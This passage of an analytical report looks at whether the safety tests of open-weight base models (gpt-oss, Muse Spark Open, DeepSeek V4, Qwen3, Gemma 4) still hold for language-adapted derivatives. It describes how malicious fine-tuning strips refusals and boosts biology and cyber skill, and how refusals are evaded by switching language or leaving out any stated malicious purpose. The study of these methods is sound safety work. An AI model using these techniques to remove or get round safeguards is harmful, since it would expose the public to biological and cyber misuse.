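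English scores would not show whether the first argument also holds for a derivative adapted to another language. A Thai version of Glimmer would probably still score below Kimi K3 in English, but if Kimi K3 were weak in Thai, the new model could give Thai readers help that no existing open model offered them.

Meta did less to establish the cyber rating. According to the card reposted by Unsloth, Meta inferred that rating and the loss-of-control rating from Glimmer being broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark. The inference is sensible for Glimmer as released, but it gives no measured baseline to someone who trains the model on more code. Glimmer is already good at coding, with a score of 76.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

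The card gives no results for a version that Meta fine-tuned to be dangerous or modified to remove refusals, and no refusal rates for chemical or biological requests. Meta may have run such tests and left them out. The card does describe the safety training, which used examples of good behaviour followed by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the model for preferred answers.

Meta says in the card that it did not evaluate Glimmer in every language in its training data, and that developers "should perform their own safety testing and tuning" for their applications and "proposed languages". This advice leaves the work to the adapting developer, and the card includes no required tests, pass marks or deadline, and no request for the results.

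Meta also recommends Glimmer for generating training data for other models. A developer could use that data to train another company's base model. The trained model might acquire some of Glimmer's abilities without containing any of its weights, so people tracking Glimmer's derivatives could miss it.

### The release of Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta gave the open model extra safety training, so it differs slightly from the one the company had been serving.

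Two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory can run it. Retraining it needs far more memory, but not an extraordinary amount of computation. By the estimate used in the previous section, continued pretraining on 33.5 billion tokens, the amount AI Singapore used for its larger model, would take about 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP:

6 × 42 billion × 33.5 billion ≈ 8.4 × 10^21

This estimate includes only the active parameters. Several companies also offer Muse Spark Open as an online service. PyTorch supports further training through TorchTitan, a tool for training large models, which can fine-tune the model on examples or with reinforcement learning. Developers who adapt the model can therefore do much more than teach it a conversational style.

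In its announcement, Meta says the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but it gives no chemical, biological or cyber scores. It also does not give a rating before safeguards, name the languages of the refusal tests or mention a version trained for dangerous capability. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon", so anyone who started adapting the model on launch day did so without that report.

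Meta may have run the test even though its announcement does not report a result. Version 2 of the framework commits the company to training a model in the dangerous domain before an open release. If the renamed framework keeps this commitment and Meta followed it, as the company says it did, Meta should have a result.

The lack of a rating before safeguards matters just as much. Meta had rated version 1.1 High for chemical and biological risk, and nothing in the announcement suggests that version 1.2 contains less hazardous knowledge. The open model may have qualified as moderate even without its refusals, for example if Meta removed some of that knowledge or changed its thresholds when it renamed the framework. Otherwise, Meta must have judged that refusals trained into the weights were enough to lower a High rating without the monitoring that had supported its earlier ratings.

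The additional safety training makes this second explanation only somewhat more likely, because Meta also gave Glimmer safety training despite rating its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Another possible defence for Meta is that Kimi K3 scores close to version 1.1 on most of the six tests and people can already download it. As with Glimmer, that would be an argument about how much the release adds to existing risk, and would not show that the model is moderate by the standard in version 2.

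Meta released the weights under the Muse Model License, which it describes as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Its announcement does not mention a duty to test derivatives. According to the search company Mixpeek, access on the model-sharing site Hugging Face is gated, so users must accept conditions or request permission before downloading. Gating can give Meta a record of who downloaded the weights, but not of what they did with them. Modified copies appeared quickly. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, offers the model in a format for local use, under the same licence and with English as its only language tag. The tag is part of Unsloth's listing and is not evidence of which languages Meta tested the model in.

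### What a derivative would need to inherit the rating

Suppose that Meta rated Muse Spark Open High before safeguards and moderate after them, with refusals making the difference. A derivative could inherit the moderate rating only if it was no more capable of causing harm than the base and its refusals were at least as strong. In symbols, where C is hazardous capability with refusals removed and S is the share of hazardous requests refused under a fixed set of attacks:

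C(derivative) ≤ C(base) and S(derivative) ≥ S(base)

Both conditions are necessary. If refusals weaken, more people can get the dangerous knowledge that led to the High rating. If capability rises, each failure to refuse becomes more serious, so the old level of refusal may no longer be enough.

A small drop in refusals can have a large effect. The April model refused 98% of BioTIER requests, or let through two in 100. Imagine a derivative that refuses 90%. It would comfortably pass the 80% minimum in Meta's framework, but would let through five times as many requests as the April model. If a user tried ten separate wordings and each had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one unsafe answer would be:

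- with 98% refusal: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%
- with 90% refusal: 1 − 0.90^10 ≈ 65%

These figures probably overstate the totals because real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse similar ones. The figures still show why meeting the minimum is not the same as matching the base model. A derivative at 90% might earn a moderate rating through its own assessment, but it could not inherit one on the ground that its safeguards were equivalent to the base model's.

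The adapting developer would have to measure refusals on the version it planned to release. Its tests should include requests that mix the new language with English, since users could switch languages to get around a refusal. Meta measured the earlier BioTIER scores on a complete service, so the appropriate comparison is with the Muse Spark Open weights running alone, which the developer can download and test itself.

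To measure capability, the developer would also need a copy of the derivative with its refusals removed. Public tests such as WMDP would detect large changes in knowledge, but the bottleneck tests are more relevant to whether someone could carry out an attack. Meta designed those tests with specialist advice, and a national laboratory would probably need help from Meta or a government institute to run comparable tests.

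If the developer offers the derivative only as an online service, it can replace some of Meta's monitoring by filtering answers, keeping records and closing the accounts of people who persist in harmful requests. The developer would need evidence that these measures work in the new language, because a filter trained mainly on English could miss a request in Tamil that it would catch in English.

A developer that publishes the derivative's weights has no such option. It would have to show that refusals alone are sufficient, even after someone else fine-tunes the model. Current refusals would probably fail that test, since Wallace and colleagues easily removed those of gpt-oss. Muse Spark Open has the same problem. If its moderate rating depends on refusals that a determined user can remove, the rating applies only to the model as Meta published it and is weak evidence about the risk of a derivative.

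If Meta could show that the weights posed only moderate risk with refusals removed and after domain-specific training, the developer would have less to test. It would mainly need to check whether its own data had added hazardous knowledge.

### Why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder. It is available through Meta's developer service and its programming tool, Muse Code (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said on launch day whether it would publish the weights. Little more than a week later, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, had cited security and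 performance.

These reasons are too general to show what threshold Meta uses. "Security" could refer to chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks or protection of the weights. If Meta was concerned about chemical and biological misuse, developers adapting Muse Spark Open would benefit from knowing what Muse Wonder could do that Muse Spark Open could not, since a derivative might close part of that gap.

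Meta compared how well Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full, a version of Muse Wonder for Muse Code subscribers, handled tasks that their later training had not targeted. Muse Wonder Full did better on these tasks than its scores on the targeted ones would have predicted. Meta attributes this to a stronger underlying model, which lets the benefits of later training spread further. The comparison covered Meta's own training, not language adaptation, but if the same pattern holds for derivatives, further training a stronger base model for one purpose could improve more abilities that nobody thought to test.

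Muse Wonder's abilities could spread beyond Meta's services even if its weights stay private. Meta plans to use it to develop specialised models for users of its Muse assistant. Meta has not said whether it will publish the weights of any of these models, but it made Glimmer from Muse Spark in much the same way and released Glimmer two months before it opened Muse Spark.

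## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the test of a maliciously fine-tuned version

Meta promised to test open models by training them in dangerous domains before release, but it reported no score from such a test in its announcement of Muse Spark Open. OpenAI published detailed results from a test of this kind on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss.

OpenAI released two text-only models under the Apache 2.0 licence, one with 117 billion parameters and one with 21 billion. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the decision to publish them, and Wallace and colleagues describe the experiments behind that decision. They experimented on the larger model because it was more capable, so "gpt-oss" below refers to that model.

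### How OpenAI built the dangerous versions

Developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was inadequate because an attacker can retrain the model. Their worst-case test, which they call malicious fine-tuning, evaluates a retrained version instead.

To make the biology version, the team removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. They trained it to search the web while reasoning, because OpenAI had already found that browsing raised biology scores. They also trained it on biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which early versions were furthest behind human experts.

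For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained a separate version of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line and standard security tools. It could also browse the web, so the team blocked sites that contained solutions. OpenAI did not try to maximise the third ability it tracks, AI self-improvement. The team judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area and doubted that a little more training would change that.

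OpenAI assumed an attacker with the skill and seven-figure computing budget described in the first section, who could do extensive further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best reinforcement-learning methods, which few outsiders could match.

### What each change added in biology

OpenAI relied mainly on four biology tests. One contains long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another tests tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists learn from colleagues or at the bench. In ProtocolQA, the model must identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. The task is the same in TroubleshootingBench, but scientists wrote up the procedures from their own work, and they are not available online.

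Wallace and colleagues published most of their scores as charts, so the figures below come from a summary on the website Paper Notes and are best treated as approximate. At least one is doubtful, because OpenAI's closed model o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge in the summary, while the fully trained gpt-oss is one point ahead in the paper.

| Model | Long-form threat questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
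|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
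| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human expert baseline | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals raised the long-form score from zero to 62.5 but made no clear difference on the other three tests. Those tests consist mostly of ordinary laboratory problems, which the released model did not refuse to answer. The score on ProtocolQA fell by four points, but this could easily be chance, because the test has only 108 questions and a score near 25% has a standard error of about four points.

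Browsing raised scores most on tacit knowledge, by 8.4 points. Anyone can connect a derivative to a search tool, so a developer who tests one without a browser and compares the results with OpenAI's final scores would make the derivative look safer than it is.

The added biology training helped surprisingly little, raising the long-form score by 4.6 points, ProtocolQA by 2.6, TroubleshootingBench by 1.1 and tacit knowledge by 0.3. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. According to the same summary, the training lowered the score slightly on three of them and raised it by 0.3 points on the fourth. Wallace and colleagues found that, averaged over SecureBio's tests, the worst-case versions scored about level with o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

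These small gains may mean that gpt-oss is hard to make more dangerous, but they are less reassuring if Wallace and colleagues used the wrong kind of training. Reinforcement learning is good at improving how a model uses what it knows, but, as they observe, many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the team did not test the effect of putting it back.

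### Why cybersecurity training changed little

The cyber version did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI, it scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without help.

gpt-oss had never refused a request in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly mattered either. The trained model did not even try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working independently, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon. This strengthens the earlier concern that ordinary training in programming could make a derivative better at hacking.

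Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far persistence alone would take an attacker. They fitted this formula to the model's results, where p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, attempts are independent, as in the earlier calculation about Meta's 75% limit. A smaller α means later attempts help less, because they tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed first.

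### The decision to release

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a High model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

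The comparison with o3 supported this conclusion. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests. If the tests measure the relevant capabilities, the fine-tuned gpt-oss must be below High too.

The margin depended heavily on laboratory troubleshooting. On the long-form questions, every model in the table far exceeded the expert baseline, except the version of gpt-oss that refused. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noted in its review of the method that o3 had beaten expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The fully trained gpt-oss scored 28.2 on ProtocolQA, against 42 for the median expert. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored about 11 points below the level OpenAI used as an indicator.

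OpenAI had been more cautious a few weeks earlier with ChatGPT agent, a closed product that can browse the web and use a computer. It treated the product as High in biology despite having no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. A precautionary rating is easier to adopt for a closed product, since the company can add safeguards and still sell it. The same rating for gpt-oss would have made publishing the weights very hard to justify, although releasing weights that nobody can recall seems to warrant at least as much caution. The o3 comparison is a reasonable answer to this objection, but outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to the High threshold.

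### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. This is a question about marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what is already available. The High threshold concerns absolute risk, which does not depend on rival models. With C* as the worst-case hazard score, T as the danger threshold and B as the score of the best existing open model, the two tests are:

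- absolute: C* < T
- marginal: C* − B is small

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier, since on most tests an existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version. SecureBio had found that version generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available to it at the time. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and its follow-up tests found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Their arrival reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss without making the model itself any safer.

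A series of releases can therefore reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one adds only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60, the best open model scores 48, and each new release scores three points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal increase of three points, but the fourth release reaches the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

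OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with rival models. This makes the argument that releasing gpt-oss adds little risk beyond those models stronger than it appears from the scores. But it also means that the rivals' absolute danger was uncertain, which is a poor reason to feel comfortable about releasing another model.

Whether to release an open model depends on its benefits as well as its absolute risk. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, weighs total harms against total benefits at different levels of capability. Its author expects release at one level to cause deaths but would not campaign against it, and considers release harmful on balance at higher levels. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue for stricter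 capability triggers for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot add safeguards after release. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models.

### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed a draft of the study to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on protocol errors, reran ProtocolQA after finding that an earlier version overstated performance, and separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. That separation was needed to tell which gains came from more knowledge.

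OpenAI rejected a proposal to use the best of several answers in all tests because it expected little improvement. It also kept ProtocolQA as a condition for the High rating, although a reviewer had suggested dropping it because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly.

METR made 17 of the recommendations. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for a High rating, such as which expert baselines a model must beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were. A developer adapting the model therefore has an estimate of the worst-case score but not the threshold, and cannot work out how much a derivative could safely improve.

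OpenAI kept METR's review narrow. It accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

In a footnote that is the most important passage for derivatives, METR notes that OpenAI did not assess whether an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker could make the model more dangerous, deliberately or by accident. METR's example, which fell outside the threat model, is a biology start-up that does "major retraining" and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

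### Which language-adapted derivatives the result covers

OpenAI's results are a good argument that ordinary derivatives need no separate test. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, using expert data and some of the best training methods in the industry, and changed its two troubleshooting scores by less than three points. A university team that trains the model on Japanese news is not trying to make it dangerous. To reach even the TroubleshootingBench indicator, the team's derivative would need to gain about 11 points more than OpenAI's most dangerous version did.

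This argument can be checked against a real adaptation. The Swallow Project (2026), a Japanese research group, adapted both gpt-oss models and released the results as GPT-OSS Swallow. The model card *GPT OSS Swallow 120B RL v0.1 MXFP4* lists 419.4 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Slides from AIST, Japan's national institute for industrial science, list the kinds of data used at each stage.

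| | OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning | GPT-OSS Swallow |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Seven figures in dollars, assumed for the attacker | Perhaps $50,000 to $540,000 for continued pretraining (estimated below) |
| Main method | Reinforcement learning | Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Data | Biology questions and protocols, or 264 security challenges | 419.4 billion tokens, including Japanese and English text, code and mathematics |
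| Aim | Raise hazardous ability | Improve Japanese and keep or improve mathematics and coding |

The budget estimate uses the same rule as before, with the 5.1 billion parameters that gpt-oss uses for each token:

6 × 5.1 billion × 419.4 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

A processor that sustained 2 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 18,000 hours. At an assumed three dollars an hour, the run would cost about $54,000, or about $540,000 if it were one-tenth as efficient. Both costs are within the imagined attacker's budget, but the amount of new text is far beyond anything OpenAI tried.

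Wallace and colleagues suggest that more pretraining on biology might not bring an attacker quick gains. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but not when training its closed model o4-mini, and the two had similar biology scores with refusals removed from both. This is weak evidence, because the models differed in other ways and halving a dataset still leaves a lot of biology. A later section examines experiments that add hazardous material directly.

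GPT-OSS Swallow's results show how much adaptation can change a model. The larger version scored 15.0 points higher than its base on a mathematics competition and 8.6 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Swallow Project has not explained the loss but suspects that its test settings may be partly responsible. A lower science score is little reason to think the model is more dangerous, but both changes are several times larger than those OpenAI produced on the troubleshooting tests. A developer adapting the model therefore cannot assume that its own training will change the model less than OpenAI's did.

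Language affects the assessment's coverage less for Japanese than for some other languages. In OpenAI's general-knowledge tests, gpt-oss scored 90.0 in English, 83.5 in Japanese, 72.3 in Swahili and 62.4 in Yoruba. A Yoruba adaptation could therefore make much more of the model's existing ability usable in the target language than a Japanese one could. OpenAI reported no hazard scores by language.

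The subject of the added data matters more. *Medical GPT OSS Swallow 120B MXFP4* builds on the Japanese derivative, and its training data includes biomedical literature. It resembles the medical model in the first section's invented example. Most medical papers have nothing to do with weapons, and published literature may not teach the bench skills that TroubleshootingBench measures. But OpenAI did not test this kind of training, so its result is a weak reason to skip testing such a model.

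The assessment also has a gap in chemistry. OpenAI's category is called "Biological and Chemical", and the malicious training included some chemistry questions, but every test named in the results concerns biology. OpenAI also noted that gpt-oss cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory, but this limit would not apply to a derivative that gained image input.

Repeated adaptation weakens the argument in another way. The first section defined R(b) as all the models that someone could make from the base with budget b. If a developer has already spent a budget of a on adapting the base, an attacker who spends b on the derivative can reach models that would have required a budget of up to a + b from the original. OpenAI's test covers only R(b). The difference is small if the developer's budget went to Japanese conversation practice, and could be large if it went to a specialist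 scientific corpus that the attacker could not have assembled.

The result is therefore good evidence that the assessment covers the biological ability of derivatives made with conversation tuning or general text, but much weaker evidence for those trained on specialist science. It provides no evidence about any derivative's refusals, because OpenAI removed the model's refusals before measuring.

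### Repeating the test in 2026

OpenAI had tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini before applying it to gpt-oss, and had used the refusal-removing step on other closed models. Tse and colleagues now treat adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary part of testing open models and expect developers to consider downstream variants, so the method has support outside OpenAI. However, published repeats of the test on later open releases are hard to find.

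OpenAI's next open release, gpt-oss-safeguard, was itself a derivative. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes it as a fine-tuned gpt-oss that classifies content according to a policy written by the developer. It is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained to label content, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Such training gives little reason to expect new biological skill, so the original result should cover this model reasonably well.

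The comparison of marginal risk against other open models has become outdated fastest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones, so the open baseline keeps rising with the frontier. Meta's published scores for Kimi K3 were 59.6 on SecureBio's human pathogen test and 58.9 on its molecular biology test, while the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 53.6 and 48.8. Test conditions probably differed, but a 2026 model that anyone can download seems to beat OpenAI's worst-case 2025 version without any malicious training, so an attacker would have little reason to start from a Japanese adaptation of gpt-oss.

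The absolute estimate is also out of date, but in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to security challenges that a precursor of o3 had produced. This brought no improvement, but teacher models have become much stronger since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that a June 2026 OpenAI model set new records on some of the organisation's biology tests. The 2025 experiment doesn't show how much gpt-oss could learn from a teacher like that.

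A national laboratory choosing a newer base model cannot use the gpt-oss result directly, and the reasoning behind it may not apply either. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and that o3 was below the High capability threshold. A base stronger than o3 would have to be compared with another model known to be safe enough, or with a published threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. If a base did, a worst-case test of it would not clear its derivatives.

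## What was published for DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma

OpenAI published far more about the dangers of gpt-oss than most developers do about their open models. Many national models are built instead on DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral or Google's Gemma. The developers of these national models can find little or nothing from those companies about how much the base model could help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

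### Which bases national models use

Developers of language-adapted models usually name the base model in the model card. In January 2025 the Japanese company CyberAgent released a Japanese version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from R1. India's Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on Mistral Small in May 2025, though it has since trained larger models from scratch. The Russian bank T-Bank built T-pro 2.0 on Qwen3 in July 2025. AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION on Gemma 3 in August 2025 and another on Qwen3 that November, then switched to NVIDIA's Nemotron.

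All of these bases are older than their developers' latest releases. If an assessment found no worrying capabilities in a stronger successor, that would give some reassurance about the older base, by the same reasoning OpenAI applied to o3 and gpt-oss, but finding such capabilities in the successor would reveal little about the base.

### What the developers published

The table covers the latest major releases from DeepSeek, Mistral and Google. For Alibaba, it covers Qwen3, which T-Bank and AI Singapore both adapted, although it is no longer the newest Qwen.

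| Release | Dangerous-capability results | Test of a modified version | What the developer did publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | None in the model card | None in the model card | Architecture, licence, types of training data |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | None in the technical report | None in the technical report | Scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and languages |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Cyber-defence scores, as a selling point | None found | Coding and cyber-defence scores |
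| Gemma 4 (2026) | None, though Google says it kept to its safety framework | None in the technical report or model card | A summary of harmful-content tests, without figures |

DeepSeek's (2026) card for V4 has no safety section. Its entry for an acceptable use policy refers customers of DeepSeek's online service to that service's terms. For people who download the weights, it mentions only the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model.

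DeepSeek had done more for R1. With its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the model, it published tests of how safely R1 answered in 50 languages and warned that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections. The tests measured unsafe answers rather than dangerous capabilities, but they would have given CyberAgent a rough idea of what to check.

Mistral published scores for something closer to a dangerous capability, but it did so to attract customers. When it opened a preview of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that uses 49 billion parameters at a time, on 6 October 2026, it listed cybersecurity among the tasks on which it considered the model the best open one. It released the weights later that month under the slogan "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders". The cybersecurity scores are relevant to attacks because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same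 skill as finding one to exploit. But a benchmark score without a danger threshold does not show whether the model is safe to release.

Three weeks of extra training between the preview and the release also raised Large 4's coding and cyber-defence scores, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Anyone who had measured the preview's hacking ability would have had to measure it again in the released model.

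*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal, Algayres and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for content that breaks Google's policies, such as hate speech, harassment, and instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. Google ran these tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for a model that people run on their own machines. The report mentions "minimal policy violations" and large improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no rates and does not name the languages tested.

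On severe risks, El Abd and colleagues write only that Google upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. The current version of that framework covers severe risks from the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. With 31 billion parameters, Gemma 4 might not count as a frontier model, just as Meta decided that Glimmer fell outside Meta's own framework. If so, Google could have kept every commitment without testing Gemma 4 for biological or cyber risks. However, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, promises "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as the company's closed Gemini models. Those could include tests for severe risks, but the only evaluations the card describes concern content policies.

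Google also released Gemma 4 in two forms, before and after instruction tuning, and its published scores are for the tuned form. Developers who plan continued pretraining often start from the untuned form, as the Chichewa project did with Gemma 3. The content test results probably do not apply to the untuned form, because most refusal training comes later.

Results for an earlier Gemma can't substitute for testing a newer one. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the largest Gemma 3 scored 42.4% and the largest Gemma 4 scored 84.3%. Part of that gain comes from letting the newer model reason before it answers, but an attacker could let it reason too. If AI Singapore moved from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, it would start with a model much better at answering science questions, even before adding its own data.

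El Abd and colleagues say that Google remains committed to monitoring how people use Gemma models downstream, a promise that Meta does not make in its framework. They do not explain how Google does this for weights on other people's computers, or what it would do if it found a dangerous derivative.

### What outside testers measured

Governments and research institutes have filled some of these gaps, mostly for Chinese models. The most active is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented its first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI describes its methods in enough detail for its scores to be useful, but it designed the comparisons to show which country is ahead, while a developer adapting a model wants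 to know whether that particular base model is safe to build on.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured only capability. The model solved an estimated 32% of 285 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Other tests covered software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The science questions came from olympiads and graduate-level exams, so they do not directly measure chemical or biological hazard.

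CAISI combined all the results into one rating. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then expressed ability in points, on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

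An overall rating like this is a poor way to check a derivative. Suppose that extra training doubled a model's odds of success on hacking tasks and changed nothing else. Its cybersecurity rating would rise by about 120 points, but its overall rating would rise by only about 24, because CAISI weights five subjects equally. That is less than CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 28 points. Developers who adapt a model should compare scores on the hazardous subject itself.

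In September 2025, CAISI tested both capability and refusal in three older DeepSeek models, as described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It found that their safeguards were much easier to bypass than those of American models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) went further. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when given ten tasks that involved writing working exploits, with no malicious purpose stated, it never refused. This matters for how a national laboratory tests its own model, because a test with only obviously criminal requests would have made GLM-5.2 look much more cautious than it was.

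For biology, CAISI measured only whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently invents a procedure would score as badly as one that knows the real procedure, so the test can't show how much biological help the model could give. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison, which included DeepSeek V4. This is some evidence that V4's refusals are weak in biology, but it doesn't measure V4's biological ability.

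CAISI states that it did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. It treats its prompting-only results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse a model. Its capability scores may also be too low. A prompt format recommended by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%, so a tester who did not know about it would have underrated the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on cyber capability. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of the model's ability to write exploits for known flaws.

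Chinese organisations have covered more kinds of risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a joint *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models, mainly for capability. It found none over a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Since November 2025, Concordia has also run a monitoring project that scores models from many companies on capability and safety, including how well they refuse harmful requests, and combines the two scores into a risk index. The separate scores show a developer whether a base model looks safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities or because it refuses many requests.

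Some of the most relevant biology scores for Qwen3 come from OpenAI, which tested the large Qwen3 Thinking model alongside gpt-oss. T-Bank and AI Singapore used a much smaller Qwen3 model, so they could treat those scores as a rough ceiling for their base model, but the scores would not cover what their own training added.

### No assessment to extend

A developer adapting gpt-oss can ask whether OpenAI's worst-case result extends to the derivative, but the makers of DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3 published no dangerous-capability result that a developer could use this way.

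In the invented example from the first section, the base scored 40, the worst-case version scored 48 and the danger threshold was 60. If the base developer publishes none of these numbers, an adapting developer can still run a public hazard test on both the base and the derivative, since it has both sets of weights. It might find that its training raised the score by three points. That would be useful to know, but a three-point rise matters a great deal if the base was at 58 and very little if it was at 40 on a well-designed test. The developer would still need a threshold, and specialists to judge whether the public test measures anything an attacker needs.

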